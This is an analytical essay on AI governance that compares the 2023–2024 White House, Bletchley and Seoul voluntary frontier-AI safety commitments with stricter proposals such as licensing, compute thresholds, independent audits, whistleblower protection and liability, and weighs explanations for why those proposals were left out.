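# AI governance proposals of 2023 that the White House, UK and Seoul commitments left out

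## What companies promised in Washington, around the UK summit and in Seoul

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained public promises about safety from the companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models existing at the time. The companies promised to test these models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish reports on them. The promises were voluntary, and no legislature voted on their wording.

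During 2023 researchers were also proposing stricter rules. None of the texts that governments brokered made any of these five proposals a duty, though some of the five left traces:

- Licensing would oblige a developer to get government permission before it trains or deploys a model.
- A compute threshold would start legal duties at a set amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).
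- Mandatory independent audits would have a body that the developer does not control assess it against a stated standard.
- Whistleblower protection would shield staff who report dangers or wrongdoing from retaliation, by law or by contract.
- Liability would make a developer pay for harm that its models cause, either where it was careless (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability).

### What a voluntary commitment is

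A government-brokered voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes at a government's invitation, in wording that the government publishes, without being legally required to make it. In the American case, President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. In July Biden convened seven companies at the White House to announce what they had agreed. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described the result as "brokered" by the administration. Officials had also consulted 20 other governments, according to the White House fact sheet copied in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) on AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents.

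Neither that fact sheet nor the full text names a drafter, so it is unclear how much of the wording came from officials and how much from the companies. Each company could, however, refuse to sign. A lawyer's commentary from Kelley Drye, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023), says the companies agreed only to what they wanted to agree to, and that other issues may have been dropped along the way.

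The White House text sets no penalty for a breach and provides for no inspector or complaints procedure. Kelley Drye argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could still act against a signatory that broke its word, because the law lets the agency challenge statements that mislead consumers. The FTC has already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State authorities have almost identical powers. *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) took the same view and added that companies that test their models and report on them produce documents that the FTC can use as evidence.

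The argument seems sound but limited. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye conceded, so there are few court rulings to go by. Some of the White House promises are also too loose for anyone to prove a breach. And the offence would be deception, which could cover a company that broke a promise to test a model, but not one that tested a dangerous model as promised, reported the results honestly and released it anyway.

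### Washington, July 2023

The seven companies that signed on 21 July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, they made eight commitments:

1. To red-team their models (attack them in order to find flaws), using both their own staff and outside experts. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
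2. To work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would found or join.
3. To protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, with cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats.
4. To offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
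5. To develop watermarks or other markers of origin, so that users can recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. To publish a report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the safety evaluations behind it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.
7. To prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
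8. To develop frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

These commitments differ a good deal in how much they require. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but it is much harder to show that it has failed to "prioritize" research or "work toward" sharing information.

The scope clause narrowed the list further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. So on the day of signing, the promises on red teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and model reports covered no model that the public could use. On a literal reading, they also left out any later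 model that only equalled GPT-4. The text is unclear about whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the date of release, a company whose models were always less powerful than its rivals' would never be covered by these promises.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Shortly after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien (2023) reviewed the commitments in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They noticed that the fifth promise covers audio and images but not text, which leaves out AI-written disinformation. They also found no account of how a company should decide whether to release its weights publicly, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other signatories. Most importantly, they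 found that nothing in the text connects red-teaming results to the decision to deploy. A company could find a serious danger, write it up and release the model without breaking any of the eight promises. Ee and O'Brien did see some early action on the commitments. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices.

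The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round of eight companies: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

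### Four texts around the UK summit

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Accounts of what was agreed there can easily conflate four texts from that week, which differ in authorship and legal weight.

On 27 October 2023 the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (the Emerging Processes document), which sets out nine processes that a frontier developer might include in its safety policies. Six of them correspond to promises that companies had already made in Washington: evaluations and red teaming, information sharing, security for model weights, vulnerability reporting, markers for AI-generated material and research on risks. The government added two more, monitoring for misuse and controls on training data. The document was not binding. It describes itself as a "potential menu" and says that the government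 is not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

The remaining process, responsible capability scaling, linked test results to decisions, a link that Ee and O'Brien had found missing in July. Before building a model, a developer would describe the level of risk it would not accept. It would then define thresholds using observations specific enough for different people with the same information to agree on whether a model had reached one. It would attach safeguards to each threshold in advance, reassess the remaining risk once they were in place, and prepare to pause development or deployment if they were not. The UK Government also suggested setting lower warning thresholds, so that a developer would not overshoot the serious ones between tests, and informing the authorities when a model crossed a threshold and again before its deployment. Officials admitted that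 the science of evaluation was too young to yield a set of tests that would reliably catch every risk, so developers would also have to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

On the same day, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their own safety policies. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan had requested them a month earlier, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Each company wrote its own policy, and there was no common text to sign. All six had signed the Washington commitments in July. Inflection, the other July signatory, was not on the government's list.

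The Bletchley Declaration is a statement by governments, and no company signed it. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and they encouraged "context-appropriate transparency", but the declaration created no duties for companies.

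The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement the UK issued as summit chair on 2 November, is the only one of the four texts that names governments and companies side by side. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. Participants only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing the next generation of models. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place before and after deployment, and planned to invest in the capacity for them. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body, to do such testing. No company promises in the statement to hand over a model by a certain date or to wait for the results.

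The phrase "state-led testing" comes from the UK Government's summary of the summit, which says that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. That is a firmer claim than the statement itself supports. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing had not yet given the institute access for it. The statement set no deadline or terms of access, so it is hard to say whether any of the three had broken a promise.

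The summary also mentions that participants raised "more ambitious policies" at Bletchley and left them for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

### Seoul, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the first 16 signatories had already signed in Washington. These were the seven companies of July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM from the second round. The other seven were Zhipu.ai from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, G42, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver. The UK Government emphasised the Chinese and Emirati signatories in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK Government updated the official page, *Frontier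 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul commitments, like the White House list, are company promises. Their opening repeats all eight Washington commitments, almost word for word, as "current best practices", and so extends them to companies that had never signed them. The scope is also wider, because the full text, available in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. That includes models from a company that has only caught up with the leaders.

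The new material consists of three outcomes, set out in eight numbered paragraphs. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it will not accept and what it does as a model approaches them.

Under Outcome 1, on managing risk, companies will assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it. They will explain how they chose those thresholds, give concrete examples and monitor how close a model has come to them (II). They will describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds (III) and the procedure for a model that reaches one (IV), and they will keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). Under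 Outcome 2, on accountability, they will assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources (VI). Under Outcome 3, on transparency, they will publish how they implement the rest, except where publication would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit (VII), and explain how outsiders take part in the process, "if at all" (VIII).

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments contains the strongest promise in any of these texts. Suppose a company decides that it will not tolerate a model that gives a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model does this. The company then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and securing the weights, and assesses the remaining risk. If the risk is now below the threshold, work can continue. If no safeguard can bring it below, the company has committed "not to develop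 or deploy a model or system at all". Sixteen companies signed up to this in Seoul, seven months after the UK had included preparing to pause in a list of practices companies could choose from.

Each company makes all the judgements that determine how much the promise restrains it. It sets the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed one and whether the safeguards suffice. The AGORA copy requires that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but no outside body has the task of assessing this. The menu suggested that developers notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, but the companies did not promise to do so. They will share details that they cannot publish with "trusted actors", again as appropriate.

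Under the Seoul commitments, the signatories' approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve", provided that the companies announce any change and give reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold it found inconvenient and publish an explanation without breaching the text of the commitments.

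## Which proposals were missing, and how completely

Before the seven companies signed in Washington, researchers had worked out in some detail what stricter oversight of frontier AI might involve. A survey from May 2023 recorded which practices experts wanted the companies to adopt, and a long paper from July 2023 described how governments could set and enforce rules. Much of what the researchers wanted reached the White House commitments, the Emerging Processes document or the Seoul commitments. The missing proposals were mostly those that would have let someone other than the company check its work or refuse it permission to proceed.

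### What experts wanted companies to do

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers defined AGI labs as companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), and included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

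Agreement was very high. On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Only one practice, notifying rival laboratories before deploying a powerful model, fell short of a majority. These are the results for the practices that come closest to the stricter proposals of that year:

| Practice | Mean, all respondents | Share who agreed | Mean, laboratory staff |
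| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission third-party audits of models before deployment | 1.8 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other laboratories | 1.7 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Have a significant fraction of staff work on safety | 1.7 | 96% | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 92% | 1.4 |
| Commission third-party audits of the company's governance | 1.3 | 86% | 1.3 |
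| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 | 78% | 0.9 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 | 73% | 0.5 |

Risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and external red teaming also had 98% agreement, and companies committed to all three in Washington or Seoul. Model audits had the same support, but the companies promised something weaker.

Registering training runs and notifying a government ranked 43rd and 46th out of 50 statements, though support for both was still clear in absolute terms. Schuett and colleagues guessed that respondents were unsure which public body should receive the information, because the statement on registration did not specify one. The 25 respondents from company laboratories liked the list as a whole better than academics or civil society did, but they were less supportive of telling a government before deployment (0.5,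 against 1.5 among academics) and of pausing. They supported reporting accidents as much as the others did. None of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, so they are weak evidence about what companies would accept.

The near-unanimity should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers chose whom to invite and conceded that they had probably favoured experts they knew. They also suspected that short, abstract statements had attracted more agreement than detailed ones would have. For example, someone can agree that laboratories should "commission third-party model audits" without deciding who picks the auditor, what standard the auditor applies or what happens when a model fails.

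A more basic limit is that every statement in the survey described something laboratories should do. Licensing and liability could not appear on the list, because a laboratory cannot license itself or write the law that decides when it must pay for harm. Their absence is therefore not evidence of what the experts thought of them. The survey also did not measure support for legal requirements, since a respondent could want every laboratory to commission audits and still oppose a law that required them.

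Some of this came up at an online workshop that the researchers held on 5 May, attended by 21 people from the same group of experts. One suggestion was that fear of liability was holding back good practice, because a laboratory that finds a risk and discloses it may be producing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Participants also stressed enforcement. They suggested that a third party could check whether laboratories followed agreed practices, and mentioned binding regulation as one way to put pressure on them.

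Whistleblower protection is different because a laboratory could promise it, but it was not among the survey's 50 statements. When the researchers asked what they had missed, respondents made 50 further suggestions. Only one respondent suggested that laboratories should "adequately protect whistleblowers". Nobody rated the idea, so the survey cannot show whether experts considered it unimportant or had not thought of it.

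### What researchers wanted governments to do

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan for the government side. It was published in July 2023, the same month as the White House announcement. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although being listed as an author did not commit anyone to every claim, or their employer to any of them.

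Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the most severe risks. A general-purpose model may acquire a dangerous ability that its developer neither expects nor detects. Once the model is in use, the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread beyond the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language model on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A regulator that waits until somebody uses a model harmfully may therefore be too late to withdraw it. They concluded that regulation had to cover development as well as deployment, and they proposed a plan with three parts.

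The plan starts with safety standards. Companies, academics, civil society and consumer representatives would draw these up, possibly with a government body coordinating, and the standards could later become legal requirements. Under a suggested initial set, developers would assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine it, decide on deployment according to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information appeared. The plan also gives two examples of how test results might determine a release. An assistant that helps to create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released under strict controls, such as identity checks on customers. An assistant that could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and order its manufacture, should not be released to anyone, and its developer should protect it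 from theft and consider deleting it.

Regulators also need visibility, meaning enough information to know what they are regulating. Companies might disclose it voluntarily, or the law might require them to. Regulators might audit companies against an established framework, either themselves or through third parties. They might also protect whistleblowers who bring safety-critical information to the authorities. In this plan, audits and whistleblower protection both give a regulator ways to learn what a company has not chosen to publish.

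The remaining part is compliance, for which Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification useful but probably insufficient. A supervisory authority could investigate companies, publicly name offenders, fine them and, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. For the riskiest activities, a government could require a licence to deploy a model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The authors did not recommend rushing into the stricter measures and thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023.

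The paper suggests a compute threshold in an appendix, as one possible way to decide which models the rules should cover. It gives 10^26 FLOP as an example but does not settle on that figure. Liability is not one of the building blocks and gets little space, perhaps because the plan was meant for harms so serious that remedies after the event would not be enough.

Four of the five stricter proposals had thus appeared in a single paper before the Washington announcement, and its authors included technical staff from some of the signatories. The companies later promised many of the standards it suggested, especially in Seoul. They adopted much less of what it proposed on visibility and compliance, because they would largely decide what governments learned, and no authority would check whether they kept their promises.

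It is harder to tell how far officials drew on the paper. In the Emerging Processes document, the UK Government cited it only in a footnote, to support the point that some training data may increase a model's dangerous capabilities. The citation does not concern licensing, audits or enforcement. But the document has only seven footnotes, so they are a poor guide to influence. Officials were evidently in contact with people who knew the stricter proposals well. The acknowledgements thank the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the paper's authors worked, for its contributions, and the companies that were publishing safety policies saw the document before publication.

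### The five proposals beside the three texts

The table below uses three grades. "Absent" means a text contains no version of the proposal. "Mentioned as an option" means the UK Government listed it for companies to consider. "Promised in weaker form" means companies committed to something with a similar purpose but less force.

| Proposal | White House commitments, July 2023 | Emerging Processes document, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
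| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Compute threshold | Absent | Threshold absent; disclosure of compute mentioned as an option | Absent |
| Mandatory independent audits | Promised in weaker form | Mentioned as an option | Promised in weaker form |
| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Liability | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Licensing, whistleblower protection and liability are missing from all three sets of commitments, and audits are the only proposal that companies promised in any form. However, several proposals marked "absent" resemble a commitment in the same text, some more closely than others.

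The closest thing to licensing is a suggestion in the UK menu that developers describe a planned model to the relevant authorities before training it, including its intended uses, training data and evaluation plans. They would also explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. An applicant for a licence might have to submit much the same information. But the authorities would have no power to refuse, so the suggestion amounts to registration, which means telling a government about a model or training run without needing its permission. The suggestion was also optional, and the UK Government acknowledged that these authorities might not exist yet. The companies promised no such notice in Washington or Seoul.

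The same passage is the reason for the divided entry on compute. It lists details that a developer might share before training, including the maximum compute it plans to use, where the hardware is and who provides it. A regulator with this information could apply a compute threshold, but the document does not set one. The scope clause in the White House text gave no quantity that anyone could measure in advance.

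The Seoul commitments do contain thresholds, but these concern the risks that a company will tolerate, not which developers have legal duties. According to the AGORA copy of the text, companies can define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors". The last phrase could include compute, but the text does not require companies to measure it.

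The claim that audits were missing needs the most qualification. In its introduction to the July commitments, the White House said that companies have a duty to subject their systems to external testing and make the results public. The numbered commitment is looser. Under it, companies would develop a red-teaming regime "including drawing on independent domain experts". These experts may well find things the company missed, but the company chooses them, decides how much access they get, and writes the public report. There is also no stated standard that a model can fail. Ee and O'Brien also pointed out that outsiders might test only an earlier version of a model, which would then be trained further before its release.

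The UK Government went further than either set of companies, but only in advice that a company could decline. It named independent audits as one way to verify that a developer follows its own policy on dangerous capabilities, and it suggested independent checks of training data. It also wanted outside evaluators to have enough time, access to versions of a model without its safeguards, and freedom, within limits, to discuss what they found. It said the market for third-party audits was still young.

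In Seoul the companies added that their risk assessments should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Their promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", is broader than the White House one because it covers a company's adherence to its own safety framework as well as its models. It is also easy to keep, since a company that let no outsider check its adherence could meet that part of the promise by saying so.

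None of the three texts covers whistleblowers, although all three address the risk that a company's own staff might steal or leak a model. The companies had made promises on insider threats, and the UK Government added screening, training and monitoring of staff. Outsiders who report problems were treated better. The companies had promised them bounties, and the UK menu also suggested "legal safe harbour" for security researchers, which would protect them from legal action for reporting vulnerabilities. None of the texts offered comparable protection to an employee who reported the same flaw to a regulator. Protecting model weights from theft is reasonable, and it is compatible with protecting people who report dangers.

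None of the three sets of commitments contains anything close to a liability provision. The FTC might bring deception cases over broken promises, but those cases would not address harm done by a model. The companies accepted no new duty to pay for such harm, and the texts did not protect them from existing law.

The introduction to the White House list describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says that new laws, oversight and enforcement would be necessary. A blank entry for July 2023 therefore shows only that a proposal was not among the commitments the companies made that month, not that the administration had rejected it.

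### A pause, a safety budget and accident reports

Three smaller ideas from 2023 were also lost or weakened on the way.

Of these proposals, a pause came closest to being adopted. No text contains an unconditional halt to the development of more powerful models. The survey's narrower idea, that a laboratory should stop if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, was absent from the White House commitments, listed as an option in the UK text, and included as a promise in the Seoul commitments, in a form close to what the survey respondents had endorsed.

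The companies promised to support safety work but did not commit to a spending figure. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The survey statement had been vaguer, specifying only "a significant fraction" of staff, and no respondent disagreed with it. In Washington the companies committed "generally" to empowering their safety teams and advancing safety research. In Seoul they promised "sufficient resources" and continued investment. Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has spent too little.

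The omission of accident reporting is the most puzzling. Of the 51 people surveyed, 49 agreed that laboratories should report accidents and near misses, and company staff were as favourable as anyone. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the law could require reports of incidents above a certain severity. Under the UK menu's detailed proposal, a developer would tell the authorities what happened, when and where, which models were involved, who was harmed and how it could have avoided the incident, and would report the gravest cases as soon as possible. The companies promised nothing equivalent. They made a general commitment in Washington, and repeated it in Seoul, to work toward sharing information, but they did not mention telling a government about accidents.

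## Four explanations for why the proposals were left out

The White House commitments were drafted in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for independent audits and the companies refused, or whether nobody raised the subject.

Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April 2023 to discuss cybersecurity and urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Three months later, watermarking was one of the eight commitments. After the May meeting with four chief executives, the White House held another on cybersecurity, this time at the companies' request, according to the official fact sheet, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary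 Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In a podcast interview on Audioboom about his first year as Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan listed the commitments and then the president's executive order as progress. These accounts suggest that both officials and companies raised topics, but they do not show what officials wanted and failed to get.

Commentators and officials have offered four kinds of explanation for what the texts left out:

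- Legal form: the missing proposals need a law, and a promise cannot do the work of a law.
- Bargaining: governments had little leverage, so companies signed up to what they already did or could easily accept.
- Immaturity: the standards, tests and auditors that strict rules depend on did not exist yet.
- Sequence: governments wanted quick promises first and meant to legislate afterwards.

More than one of these may be true, and the mix may differ between Washington and London.

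### A promise cannot do the work of a law

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments could not bind other companies, give an agency powers that Congress had not granted it, or create a general right for injured people to sue.

Michael Depp, one of the CNAS researchers, complained that the administration had so far produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks. He wrote that going further would "require congressional action". DailyAI reported that the White House Chief of Staff, Jeff Zients, had promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the commitments, but Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, doubted that even these existing promises were enforceable. They argued that it made little sense to ask the FTC to enforce an agreement it had not joined, on a subject it had no statutory authority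 to regulate. They thought that if AI needed regulation, Congress should pass a law with careful instructions for an agency.

The FTC would not need to be a party to the commitments to bring the deception cases that Kelley Drye had in mind, but it could not use those cases to add a proposal missing from the text.

The commitments could not bind other companies, but in July 2023 this mattered less than it might seem. Tim Fist, also at CNAS, pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. He thought so many developers could build narrower systems that getting similar promises from all of them would be nearly impossible. Promises could therefore work at the frontier as long as few companies could reach it. A government would have to persuade each new competitor to sign a pledge, whereas a law would apply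 to it automatically.

The argument from legal form is almost self-evident for licensing, compute thresholds and liability. It is much weaker for audits and whistleblower protection. A company can hire an auditor and agree in advance to publish the findings, and it can write whistleblower protection into its employment contracts.

Companies could have promised voluntary substitutes even for the proposals that need a law, such as notifying a government before any training run above a stated amount of compute, delaying a release until a public institute had reported on the model, or setting money aside for people harmed by a model. Fist wanted the commitments paired with ways for companies to prove that they had kept them, which a voluntary text can also include. The voluntary nature of the commitments therefore does not explain why the companies offered so few measures of this kind.

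### Companies signed what cost them little

Companies have to agree to voluntary commitments, so what a government can get from them depends partly on what it can threaten. In July 2023 the White House could not credibly threaten a new law, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and Democrats the Senate. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) called getting a bipartisan bill to Biden's desk "an incredibly difficult task". Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told Tech Brew (2023) that the White House "might feel stymied by the split Congress" and wanted to look as if it was doing something. Nonnecke, who viewed the commitments much more favourably, thought they might be the strongest steps possible given how often party politics impedes AI legislation in the United States.

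On this view, the companies mostly promised to keep doing what they already did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that many established companies already used independent testers and that some published papers on the risks of their own research. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, drew on the history of social media when he said in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) that many companies "offer a lot of lip service". Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* criticised the commitments for letting companies decide when to consult civil society on safety standards.

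Signing may also have had a strategic benefit. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggested that the commitments might guide future regulation, or perhaps forestall it, because Congress would feel less urgency if companies behaved well on their own. If so, companies had reason to sign but also to keep the text undemanding.

Officials denied that the commitments merely recorded what companies were already doing. One told reporters that the commitments would change what companies did in some cases, according to FedScoop. In Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023), an official said the aims were getting all the companies to adopt practices that some already followed and "pushing the envelope" on safety, security and transparency. Getting every signatory to do what the most careful ones did would be a real improvement,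 but it would also mean that existing company practice largely determined how demanding the text was, which is close to what the critics claimed.

The Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks stay above a company's thresholds is harder to dismiss as existing practice, because keeping it could one day be very expensive. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, which suggests a more plausible version of the bargaining explanation, in which companies would accept demanding promises as long as they still made the judgements. This would explain why licences and independent audits were left out, since both let someone outside the company make a judgement.

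Two facts fit this explanation poorly. Laboratory staff in the May 2023 survey favoured reporting accidents to governments, yet no company promised to do so, and some companies had publicly backed licences. Neither fact is decisive, because staff do not set company policy and a company can endorse an idea that it does not expect to become law.

More seriously, bargaining can explain almost any omission after the event, because one can suppose that the companies refused whatever is missing. Testing the explanation requires independent evidence of what the companies wanted, such as their responses to bills.

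### The tests and auditors did not exist yet

An official who issues licences has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" for frontier models. Testers typically chose an unwanted behaviour and tried to provoke it with ad hoc techniques. A test suitable for regulation would give comparable results across models, leave little to the tester's discretion and strongly indicate whether a model had a dangerous ability. The methods of the time lacked many of these features.

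Anderljung and colleagues therefore wrote that before adopting strict enforcement, governments should invest in standards and the tests needed to apply them, and have a technically informed way to update the requirements. Otherwise, early misunderstandings could become fixed in law. Regulators also needed enough expertise of their own, or they would depend on the companies for information and might end up serving the companies' interests. The rules had to avoid entrenching the largest companies and burdening research, including AI safety research.

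Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) made a more sceptical version of the argument that November in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford University policy brief. They examined four regimes: disclosure to the public, registration with a regulator, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether compliance would reduce the harm it targeted without worsening others, and whether compliance was feasible, both technically (whether the necessary methods exist) and institutionally (whether the government has the staff and authority).

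They argued that rules could go wrong in two ways. In a "regulatory mismatch", the rule does not suit the harm. For example, US guidance on hiring checks whether an employer hires protected groups at a rate at least 80% of the majority group's. An algorithm that applied this strictly might act as a quota, which anti-discrimination law disfavours. In a "value conflict", a rule serves one aim at the expense of another. Limits on data collection protect privacy, but they have left federal agencies without the demographic data needed to check for unequal treatment.

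Their objections to three of the stricter proposals were specific:

- Licensing would require a dedicated agency, criteria for who could apply and standards for judging models before release. Setting this up would take months, if not years, and the costs would fall hardest on smaller developers.
- A threshold based on compute would invite evasion, because a developer could train several models below it and combine their outputs. It would also miss small models that turned out to be powerful.
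- Audits could become rubber stamps if the standards were malleable and the audited companies hired the auditors.

Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were choosing government jobs, so expertise would be scarce under any of these regimes. Guha and colleagues also worried about governments' reliance on advice from industry. The number of organisations lobbying on AI had grown from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022.

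The full article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), opens with the 2010 announcement of a computer-designed life form, which led to fears that amateurs would make bioweapons. Those fears had not come true when the article was written. In a more recent study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots gave students information about causing a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds little to what is already public, tighter control of biological laboratories may reduce the risk more than licensing the model. They compared Wikipedia with the chatbots of 2023, so their finding may not hold for later models.

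This work shows that strict rules would have been hard to implement, but it cannot show that the commitments omitted them for that reason. The Stanford brief came out after the Washington announcement, and the article excludes political feasibility to concentrate on design and enforcement.

Guha and colleagues still wanted governments to do more than accept promises. They recommended both voluntary and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, complemented by lightweight registration. They also wanted government oversight of third-party auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of public companies. They wrote that incident reporting would take relatively few technical or institutional resources, so immaturity is a poor explanation for its absence from the companies' promises.

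Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *From Principles to Rules*. They assumed that many safety practices were still nascent and that regulators had limited expertise, but also that developers' incentives differed from the public interest. They advised making broad principles legally binding at once, having regulators and third parties supervise compliance closely, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improved. On that view, immature safety practices are a weak reason to have no law, because a law can be written in general terms first.

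Technical immaturity explains some omissions well, such as the lack of a promise to watermark text. Caleb Withers of CNAS called this a missed opportunity, though he acknowledged that paraphrasing could defeat a text watermark. Guha and colleagues doubted that reliable text watermarks were feasible yet. For this omission, the technical explanation is at least as convincing as company pressure.

The argument is much weaker for whistleblower protection, because an employer can promise not to punish staff who report dangerous capabilities without having a reliable test for them. For liability, its strength depends on the type of claim. Courts might struggle to decide negligence claims while good practice was unsettled, because they would have to judge how careful a developer should have been. Strict liability would not require that judgment.

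### Law was supposed to follow

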